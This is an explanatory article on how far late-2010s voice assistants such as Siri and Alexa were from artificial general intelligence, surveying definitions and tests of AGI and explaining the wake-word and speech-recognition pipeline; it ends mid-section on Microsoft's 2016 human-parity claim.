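# How far voice assistants of the late 2010s were from artificial general intelligence

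## Voice assistants and the idea of general AI, 2016 to 2019

A voice assistant is software that takes a spoken request and answers it or carries it out. For example, a user can ask for the weather and hear a forecast in a synthetic voice, or ask for a ten-minute timer and the program will start one. Between 2016 and 2019 the best-known assistants were Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. They ran on hundreds of millions of phones and smart speakers.

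In the same years, companies and newspapers talked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system able to handle the range of mental tasks people can, including new ones. No such system existed, but voice assistants answered when spoken to, so it was natural to wonder how close they were to AGI.

### From Siri to Google Assistant

Siri grew out of military research. In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a five-year effort to build a virtual assistant called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), with 500 people and $150 million. Giacaglia (2022), in *Voice Assistants (Siri)*, calls it the largest AI program in history to that date. At SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, Adam Cheyer assembled the pieces that the various laboratories produced. CALO was still a prototype, not ready for people to use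 on their own devices. On the side, Cheyer built a more limited assistant that was better suited to the smartphones then appearing, and this second design led to Siri. Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber founded Siri, Inc., SRI licensed CALO's technology to them in return for a stake, and Apple bought the company for $200 million in April 2010. On 4 October 2011 Apple presented Siri as part of the iPhone and showed it looking up the weather, setting an alarm and checking the stock market.

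Microsoft put Cortana on phones as well. Amazon, whose own phone had just flopped, instead announced the Echo, a $199 loudspeaker with Alexa inside, on 6 November 2014. Pressman (2019) points out in *Alexa Turns 5* that the Echo was new because it could be controlled only by voice, whereas a frustrated user of Siri or Cortana could go back to the touchscreen. Google Assistant followed in 2016.

Amazon's engineers at first added each new area of knowledge to Alexa themselves. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, thought this was too slow, and the company opened Alexa to outside developers, who could write add-on programs called skills. Alexa's range grew because many people wrote these programs. By November 2019 there were more than 100,000 skills, for word games, jokes, calendars, translation and much else.

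### How many people used them

The largest figures from these years are counts of devices. Amazon (2019) reported in January of that year that more than 100 million devices with Alexa had been sold, including other companies' products as well as the Echo. Google's figure was close to a billion, but as RAIN News' *Over 100-million Alexa-enabled devices sold; Google has nearly a billion for Assistant* explains, Google builds its assistant into Android, the most widely used mobile operating system. Google's total included phones that could run the assistant even if their owners never spoke to it.

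Gallup, working with Northeastern University, surveyed a random sample of 3,297 US adults by mail in September and October 2017. Of these, 47% used a voice assistant on their smartphone and 22% used one in the home, such as Alexa or Google Home, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Use of assistants differed little by age or education, unlike use of navigation apps or streaming services.

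A telephone survey of 1,002 adults at the end of December 2018, published by National Public Media, the sponsorship arm of the American radio network NPR, put smart speaker ownership at 21%, or about 53 million people. Ownership almost certainly grew during 2018, even though Gallup had reported 22% a year earlier. Gallup asked about use rather than ownership, and several people can use one speaker. NPR's figures show 14 million new owners during 2018, which implies about 39 million at the end of 2017. The number of speakers in US households rose from 66.7 million to 118.5 million over the same twelve months, since many owners bought a second or third.

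Those speaker counts are uncertain. Pressman cites an estimate from the research firm eMarketer that Amazon would have sold 49 million smart speakers by the end of 2019, or 63% of the market. That implies fewer than 80 million speakers from all makers, far below NPR's total for American homes alone a year earlier. The disagreement doesn't change the broad picture that about a fifth of American adults had a smart speaker at home by the end of the decade, and that about half were already talking to their phones in 2017.

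Smart speaker owners mostly made simple requests. In the spring of 2019, NPR surveyed 812 owners online about their use in the past week. It found that 77% had asked for music, 75% for the weather and 74% for the answer to a general question, while 53% had set a timer or alarm and more than a third had asked for a joke. People who had owned a speaker for three months or less used an average of 11.7 different functions a week, compared with 7.0 among those who had owned one for two years or more. These figures suggest that owners did not give their speakers a wider range of tasks as they gained experience, although the survey compared different people at one time and so cannot prove that anyone's use declined.

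### Machine learning in brief

Assistants and most of the well-known AI research of the period relied on machine learning. In this approach, a person supplies examples, called training data, and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, instead of writing the rules as in ordinary programming.

The program was usually a neural network, which is a long calculation made up of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation to the total and passes it to units in the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. Training then adjusts the weights without anyone choosing their individual values. It compares the output for an example with the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and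 repeats this over a great many examples.

Apple had moved Siri's speech recognition to a neural network in 2014. Giacaglia describes how Apple trained a network on recordings, represented as series of numbers, paired with the words spoken in them. Once trained, such a network can transcribe recordings that were not among its examples. Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system was trained on or designed for, and it comes in degrees. An unfamiliar voice saying ordinary words differs only slightly from the training data, while a request of a kind that no developer had thought of differs much more. A system that handles the first well may still fail at the second.

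Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, for instance a thousand recordings with correct transcripts and a count of the errors. The items have to stay out of the training data, because a system trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) insist on this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They also insist on giving the same tasks to a broad sample of adults under the same conditions, because a high score without that comparison is little evidence of how close a machine is to human ability.

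### Narrow, weak, strong and general

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) says that Deep Blue could perhaps also have beaten him at multiplication, but at nothing else.

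The older terms weak and strong AI mark a different distinction from narrow and general AI. *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, introduced them. Weak AI, for Searle, was the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle attacked the strong view with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The written answers look like those of a native speaker, yet the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. His argument concerns understanding and sets no limit on how many tasks a machine might perform, so even a machine that could do every job in the economy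 would not settle whether it understood anything.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared, as far as anyone has found, in a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was worried about how automated factories and armies would affect the balance of power. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines AGI as machines that at least equal the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud added that the machines need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

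Hardly anyone noticed the term's first use, and it was later coined again. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI and thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a better one in "2002 or so". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel objected that "strong AI" already had a settled meaning from Searle, and that its natural antonym, "weak", was a poor description of a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. Goertzel also thought the new name was flawed, because no real intelligence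 is completely general.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel set out the contrast between narrow AI and AGI that later readers adopted. They describe narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as medical diagnosis or driving, and AGI as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in different domains. They also wanted AGI to control itself and have "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud's definition had required much less, and definitions of AGI have never fully converged. Pennachin and Goertzel write that general intelligence was the field's original aim, but few researchers still worked on it directly because it had proved so hard. Some colleagues, they add, viewed the attempt much like trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

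### Who was trying to build AGI

By 2016 the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) had regained some respectability, chiefly through DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought in 2014. The International Business Times reported that its co-founder Demis Hassabis compared it to the Apollo programme. He wanted to build machines that could learn many different tasks, and then to apply their intelligence to every other problem. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit. In its charter, it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits to trying to build it directly.

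Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was large at first. Hassabis led roughly 200 computer scientists and neuroscientists at DeepMind in March 2016, according to an article that Angela Guess excerpted that month. OpenAI listed a full-time staff of 60 on an early mission page. Amazon had about 1,000 people working on Alexa and the Echo in the middle of 2016, according to a figure from Bezos repeated by Quartz. Fortune (2017) reported that the number had reached 5,000 by September 2017, and an Amazon executive confirmed to Business Insider in January 2019 that it was 10,000. Amazon thus had about five times as many people working on its assistant in 2016 as DeepMind had in total, and that staff grew tenfold in under three years. Headcount is a crude measure because a product needs many people who do no research.

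Seth Baum searched published sources for every active AGI project and found 45 (*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2017). A summary of the survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, lists the three largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic consortium. The count was too low, and three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues used a wider search to raise it to at least 70 projects active in 2017. Most of the additions were small, and 49 of the 70 fell into the two lowest of five size classes. Projects ranged from what looked like one person's hobby to teams of more than 100 full-time staff.

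Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched the big technology companies carefully and found no AGI project at Amazon or Apple, though they relied on public information and could have missed a secret one. Their list includes Google and Microsoft because of DeepMind and Microsoft's AI research group, not because of the companies' voice assistants.

Large investments began to arrive at the end of the period. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a new legal structure, in particular because it needed to raise more capital, as Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Even so, Fortune described AGI as "a kind of religious argument" within Silicon Valley, something people either believed in or did not.

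Researchers who believed in general AI and the teams that built voice assistants both trained neural networks on large amounts of data, and at Google they worked for the same parent company. The assistant teams had products in tens of millions of homes that could do tasks such as setting a timer. The researchers were trying to build a system that could learn any job, which nobody had done.

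## What counted as general intelligence

How far Siri or Alexa was from AGI depends on what AGI means. By 2019 researchers had proposed a mathematical formula, several practical tests and a number of definitions based on paid work, and they have proposed more since. Nearly all of these concern what a system can do and leave aside Searle's question of whether it understands anything. Only a few of the researchers mentioned voice assistants, but each definition implies how close an assistant of 2018 was to AGI.

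### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out the most ambitious definition, a single equation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarizes definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

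An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards because, as in animal research, a tester cannot assume that the subject will understand instructions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses each round how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should eventually notice and change its guess.

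An agent's score is a weighted total over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and Σ is an instruction to add up the terms for every environment that a computer program can describe.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
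- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The sum needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average.

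A toy case with three environments, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, shows how the sum works. The columns give each agent's V in each environment.

| Agent | 2 bits (weight 0.25) | 3 bits (weight 0.125) | 5 bits (weight 0.03125) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect only in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Fairly good in all three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |
| Perfect only in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

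The all-rounder scores almost eight times as much as the agent that has mastered only the most complex environment, as one would want from a measure of general ability. But it scores slightly less than an agent that can do only the simplest task, and it would need a V of about 0.62 in every environment to pull ahead. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which depend on the reference computer. If a different computer could describe the same three environments in 3, 3 and 4 bits, the all-rounder would score 0.188 and the specialist in the first environment only 0.125.

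Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference computer can alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but had no elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

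Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop with the right output. A tester could still estimate the score by trying an agent in a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can keep getting closer to the value without ever finishing.

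The formula can still rank simple cases. Legg and Hutter reasoned that Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it could do nothing in the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. By the same reasoning, an assistant of 2018 would probably score very low. It worked in the setting its developers had prepared, but it could not learn from rewards how to act in an unfamiliar one. A person's score is harder to guess because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might score higher.

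### Tests of conversation, coffee and employment

Practical tests are narrower than this mathematical approach, but people can observe the results. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a machine and a human. If judges could not reliably tell the two apart, they should accept the machine as intelligent. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a version of this test, the $100,000 Loebner Prize. To win, a program would have to fool roughly half the judges during 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and pictures.

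A voice assistant of 2018 would have failed Turing's test, since its makers had designed it to take requests and not to pass for a person. But failing the test is weak evidence about intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine would have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic to pass. Judges in one contest took a real person for a machine, and one judge explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Passing is doubtful evidence as well, because a program could in principle look up its replies in an enormous table.

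Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, unintentionally inspired a very different test in a 2007 interview, when he doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) set out rules for the test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot knocks at the door of someone who knows nothing about robotics, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week's practice.

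Voice assistants fail the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen because they have no arms, which has little to do with intelligence. Even if the householder did the physical work and described what was in each cupboard, the assistant would still have had to work out what was missing, ask about it and change the plan if there were no filters. Adams and colleagues regarded this as the real advance, because the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Assistants in 2018 waited for a user to find and state the problem.

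Adams and colleagues also worried that a developer could cheat on any test consisting of a list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a simple front end to choose between them. They called this the "big switch statement", which is a fair description of Alexa and its skills. MIRI imagined a similar "Kludge AI", made from the best narrow programs available, which would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI admits that individual people are also bad at most things, but a person can apply what they learned in one field to another, which is called transfer, and the Kludge AI could not necessarily do so. Each new skill lengthened the list of requests Alexa could handle but did not help it handle requests that were not on the list. Adams and colleagues did not rule out that human intelligence is itself a very large switch statement,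 but they chose not to work from that assumption.

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes a 2005 proposal by Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, to replace Turing's test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the share of those jobs that machines could perform. Nilsson later required only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer used them to do so, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway. Nilsson's lecture slides list examples including receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

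A receptionist's job comes closest to what an assistant did. In 2018 an assistant could put an appointment in a calendar, but a receptionist also has to deal with whoever walks through the door. On Nilsson's scale, the assistants of that year had automated small parts of some jobs but, as far as the evidence goes, no whole job. No single person could pass Nilsson's test either, but MIRI still preferred it, reasoning that a machine with general intelligence could train itself for one job after another.

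### Definitions in terms of work

Surveys of AI researchers used definitions close to Nilsson's. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 and received 352 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. They meant this to capture the familiar idea of human-level or general AI, but made it stricter than the definition in an earlier survey, which required only that a machine could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

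Small changes in wording matter a good deal. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the full automation of labor instead, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. The two definitions are logically similar, but the forecasts for full automation were decades later. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) set a lower threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and compared machines with the median person paid to do each one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) returns to "every task", leaves out roles such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage, and adds the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

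OpenAI's charter, reported in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine that beat people at 95% of tasks would probably be AGI by OpenAI's definition and would pass the 2019 survey's threshold, but it would not be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by Grace and colleagues' definition.

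A voice assistant in 2018 outperformed human workers at a few tasks, at least on price. Alexa, for example, could read out the weather at any hour for less than it would cost to hire a person to do it. But these tasks made up a tiny share of paid work, and the assistant was not autonomous in any strong sense, since it usually did nothing until somebody spoke to it.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) criticizes economic definitions on two grounds. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market price. And legal or social barriers might keep a machine from doing a job it is capable of, so a definition that depends on economic value could miss it. Neither objection would qualify the voice assistants as AGI, since a lack of customers was not why they fell short.

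### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Economic definitions are based on what a machine can do, however it acquired the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that only the second, which economic definitions leave out, is intelligence.

Skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in a person, but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers. Researchers had missed this distinction before. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual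 endeavor". Deep Blue later showed that a machine could succeed at chess without doing so.

Developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. A fair measure of intelligence must therefore account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it then had, how far the new tasks differed from that experience, and how wide a range of tasks the measure covers. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet designed a test on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

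Legg and Hutter's formula also gives a higher score to an agent that learns quickly, since a slow learner misses rewards, but it does not lower the score for knowledge that the designers built in. Their definition covers every environment that a program can describe, while Chollet rejects that kind of universality as a goal and defines generality by the range of tasks within human experience.

Chollet describes a scale of generalization. At the bottom are programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, as when a program trained on pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. A robot that passed the coffee test would have it, as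 would a car that could drive itself anywhere. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. The only known examples are humans and possibly some other animals.

Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those its developers also did not anticipate. Assistants had local generalization, which is enough for a speech recognizer to cope with an unfamiliar voice, since its developers expected it to meet new speakers. Coping with kinds of request that the developers had not foreseen would have taken broad generalization.

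Chollet lists AI assistants and self-driving vehicles among the systems with which the field was trying to reach broad generalization. He writes that "arguably, even the most advanced AI systems today" had not reached it. This was the informed opinion of someone who worked at a company that made an assistant, but he did not test any assistants to form it. If he was right, the assistants of 2019 were still at the level of local generalization, with two levels above it.

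### Where later definitions put the assistants

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI in 2023 and replaced the single finish line with a grid. One direction is performance, in comparison with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, with one column for narrow systems and another for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability adds to a system's generality in their view, but AGI does not require it. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, reprint the grid with an extra column for systems of middling breadth, and leave the assistants in the narrow one. In the original two columns, and without the bottom level for software that involves no AI, it looks like this:

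| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant; IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (writing checker), Dall-E 2 (image generator) | None |
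| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) | None |

Siri and Alexa thus rank one performance level above ChatGPT, but as narrow rather than general AI. Improving at the same tasks would have moved them toward Deep Blue's level but never made them AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions of AGI, though OpenAI's is closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

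Morris and colleagues call all their placements, including those of the voice assistants, approximate, and say that a firm classification would require a standard set of tests, which did not exist. The table also does not specify the task at which Siri matched the median skilled adult. That claim is plausible for setting an alarm but much less so for answering general questions.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and propose a way to score systems against that standard. The score covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and the processing of sound, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is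 AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

These totals weight all ten abilities equally, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it had covered 57% of the distance to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score any voice assistant. One would probably have earned some points for speech recognition, whereas GPT-4 got zero for processing sound. It would have scored low on writing, mathematics and reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

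In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind published the framework by Burnell and colleagues, which also divides intelligence into ten parts but does not combine them into one number. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. For each of the ten, testers would calculate the percentage of adults in the comparison sample that the system outperforms.

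The low points in the resulting profile matter most, because Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They would also test a system together with its built-in tools, so Alexa would get credit for whatever its add-on programs could do. It would still have scored very low on learning, since a user could not teach it a new kind of task by explaining it. So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when the paper came out.

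### Whether AGI is a usable concept

Some people doubt that AGI means anything definite, because so many definitions are in circulation. In 2013, MIRI said one of the most common objections it heard was that nobody can say much about AGI if the term is ill-defined. The objection has gained force since then, because the definitions now give conflicting answers about real systems. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares four approaches, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of mental abilities and the acceleration of scientific research. The same model can do well by one and badly by another.

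Company leaders have meanwhile used the term AGI without defining it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Huxiu, Brockman told reporters that AGI had become more of a concept of mission or spirit. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* likewise describes a technical term whose meaning has shifted.

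MIRI replied that people often do useful work with a concept before they can define it exactly, and gave "number" and "self-driving car" as examples. Morris and colleagues offer a more practical answer. They propose recording how well a system performs and over what range, instead of looking for a single moment of arrival. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to a similar view. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time".

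Huxiu goes further and argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since a machine that had achieved it would end the argument. This does not follow, because people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about any machine that meets some definitions but not others.

The objection is strong for systems near the boundary, such as GPT-6, because whether they qualify depends on the definition. It is much weaker for the 2018 versions of Siri and Alexa, which fell short under any definition because they could not do most paid work, or even one whole job, or learn an unfamiliar task by themselves. Without an agreed scale, though, the distance cannot be expressed as one number. An assistant might have scored a few percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues for recognizing speech, but it would have scored zero on Nilsson's, which measures the fraction of jobs a system can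 do.

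## How an assistant turned speech into an action

Suppose that in 2018 someone said to an Amazon Echo, "Alexa, ask for my horoscope for Tuesday." Several programs had to process that sentence, one after another, before the Echo could answer. In *Speech To Semantics*, Rao, Raju and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Home. The device detected the wake word, the name that starts a request, and computers in the company's data centers generally did the rest.

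| Stage | What it produced from the horoscope request |
|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | A signal to start sending sound to Amazon |
| Speech recognition | The text "ask for my horoscope for tuesday" |
| Routing | The choice of one horoscope program among tens of thousands of Alexa skills |
| Intent classification | The action wanted, GetHoroscope |
| Slot filling | Date: Tuesday. Star sign: missing |
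| Call to a web service | The text of a horoscope, supplied by the Alexa skill's developer |
| Speech synthesis | A spoken reply |

The user never named an Alexa skill or gave a star sign, so the system also had to make up for what was missing.

### The wake word

A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but the device should send nothing to the company until it detects the wake word, so the detector has to run on the speaker's own modest processor. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of speakers that switch on by mistake, reports that an Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes and kept the processor busy about half the time. That model could also detect "Stop", which interrupts a request.

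Apple's *Hey Siri* describes how the phrase was detected. At each instant, a neural network estimated how likely the incoming sound was to be each of a set of speech sounds. Another calculation combined those estimates over time into a score for the whole phrase "Hey Siri", and Siri started up if the score passed a threshold. A low threshold made the device start when someone on television said something similar, while a high one made it sometimes fail to respond to its owner.

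*Small Footprint Convolutional Recurrent Networks for Streaming Wakeword Detection* (2020), from Amazon's Alexa research group, treats false starts as the key problem. An assistant that starts by mistake can upload a private conversation, so companies began to run a second check on their own computers. Apple has described a more elaborate version of its system, in which further programs check the detector's result, identify the speaker and examine the whole request to judge whether the person was talking to Siri.

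### From sound to words

A recognizer works on numbers, so the first step is to measure the sound. Rao and colleagues cut each recording into windows of 25 milliseconds, starting 10 milliseconds apart, and described each window by 64 numbers for the energy in different bands of pitch. A request that lasts two seconds becomes roughly 200 windows, or nearly 13,000 numbers. The recognizer then searches for the string of words that most probably produced them:

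best w = the w that maximizes P(w) × P(a|w)

- a is the recorded sound and w is a candidate string of words.
- P(a|w) is the probability of that sound if the person said those words. The part of the recognizer that estimates it is the acoustic model, trained on recordings with transcripts.
- P(w) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, whatever the sound. It comes from a language model, trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. In these years a recognizer's language model could be a neural network or a simpler table of how often short runs of words occur.

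The product comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the words w given the sound a as P(w) × P(a|w) / P(a). Since P(a) is the same for every candidate, the search can omit it.

Suppose a user asks for a fifteen-minute timer but mumbles the end of the word, so that the sound scores 0.6 for "fifty" and 0.4 for "fifteen". If people ask for fifteen minutes three times as often, the language model might give the two sentences 0.01 and 0.03. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.006 for "fifty" and 0.012 for "fifteen", so the recognizer correctly chooses "fifteen". Using knowledge of what people usually say helps the recognizer with common requests but makes it more likely to mishear unusual ones. A user who wanted fifty minutes and mumbled in the same way would also get fifteen.

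No computer can try every string of words, because even a six-word string has about 8 × 10²⁶ possibilities with a vocabulary of 30,500 words, the size Microsoft's researchers used in 2016. Their system made a first pass with a simple language model, kept the 500 best candidates and rescored them with slower neural networks.

Alexa's recognizer also took into account which program, or "skill", the user was talking to. It combined a general language model with a small grammar specific to each skill, according to *Just ASK* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a description of Alexa's design by the Amazon engineers who built it. Inside a horoscope skill, that grammar would make "Libra" a more likely guess than "library".

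### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recognizer is its word error rate. A tester lines up the recognizer's transcript with a correct one and counts the words substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognizer's error rate counts every word equally, but an assistant depends on a few of them. If a person says "set a timer for fifteen minutes" and the recognizer returns "set a timer for fifty minutes", it has substituted one word in six, an error rate of about 17%, and the timer will go off 35 minutes late. If the recognizer instead returns "set timer for fifteen minute", it has dropped one word and substituted another, an error rate of 33%, but the timer will probably be right.

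### The race with human transcribers

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its recognizer had reached human parity, meaning it made no more errors than professional transcribers. The test used two standard collections of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

Researchers had long cited a human transcription error rate of 4%, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. They added the test calls, without comment, to a batch of recordings that Microsoft already sent to a transcription company every week. One transcriber wrote out each recording, and another listened again and corrected the text.

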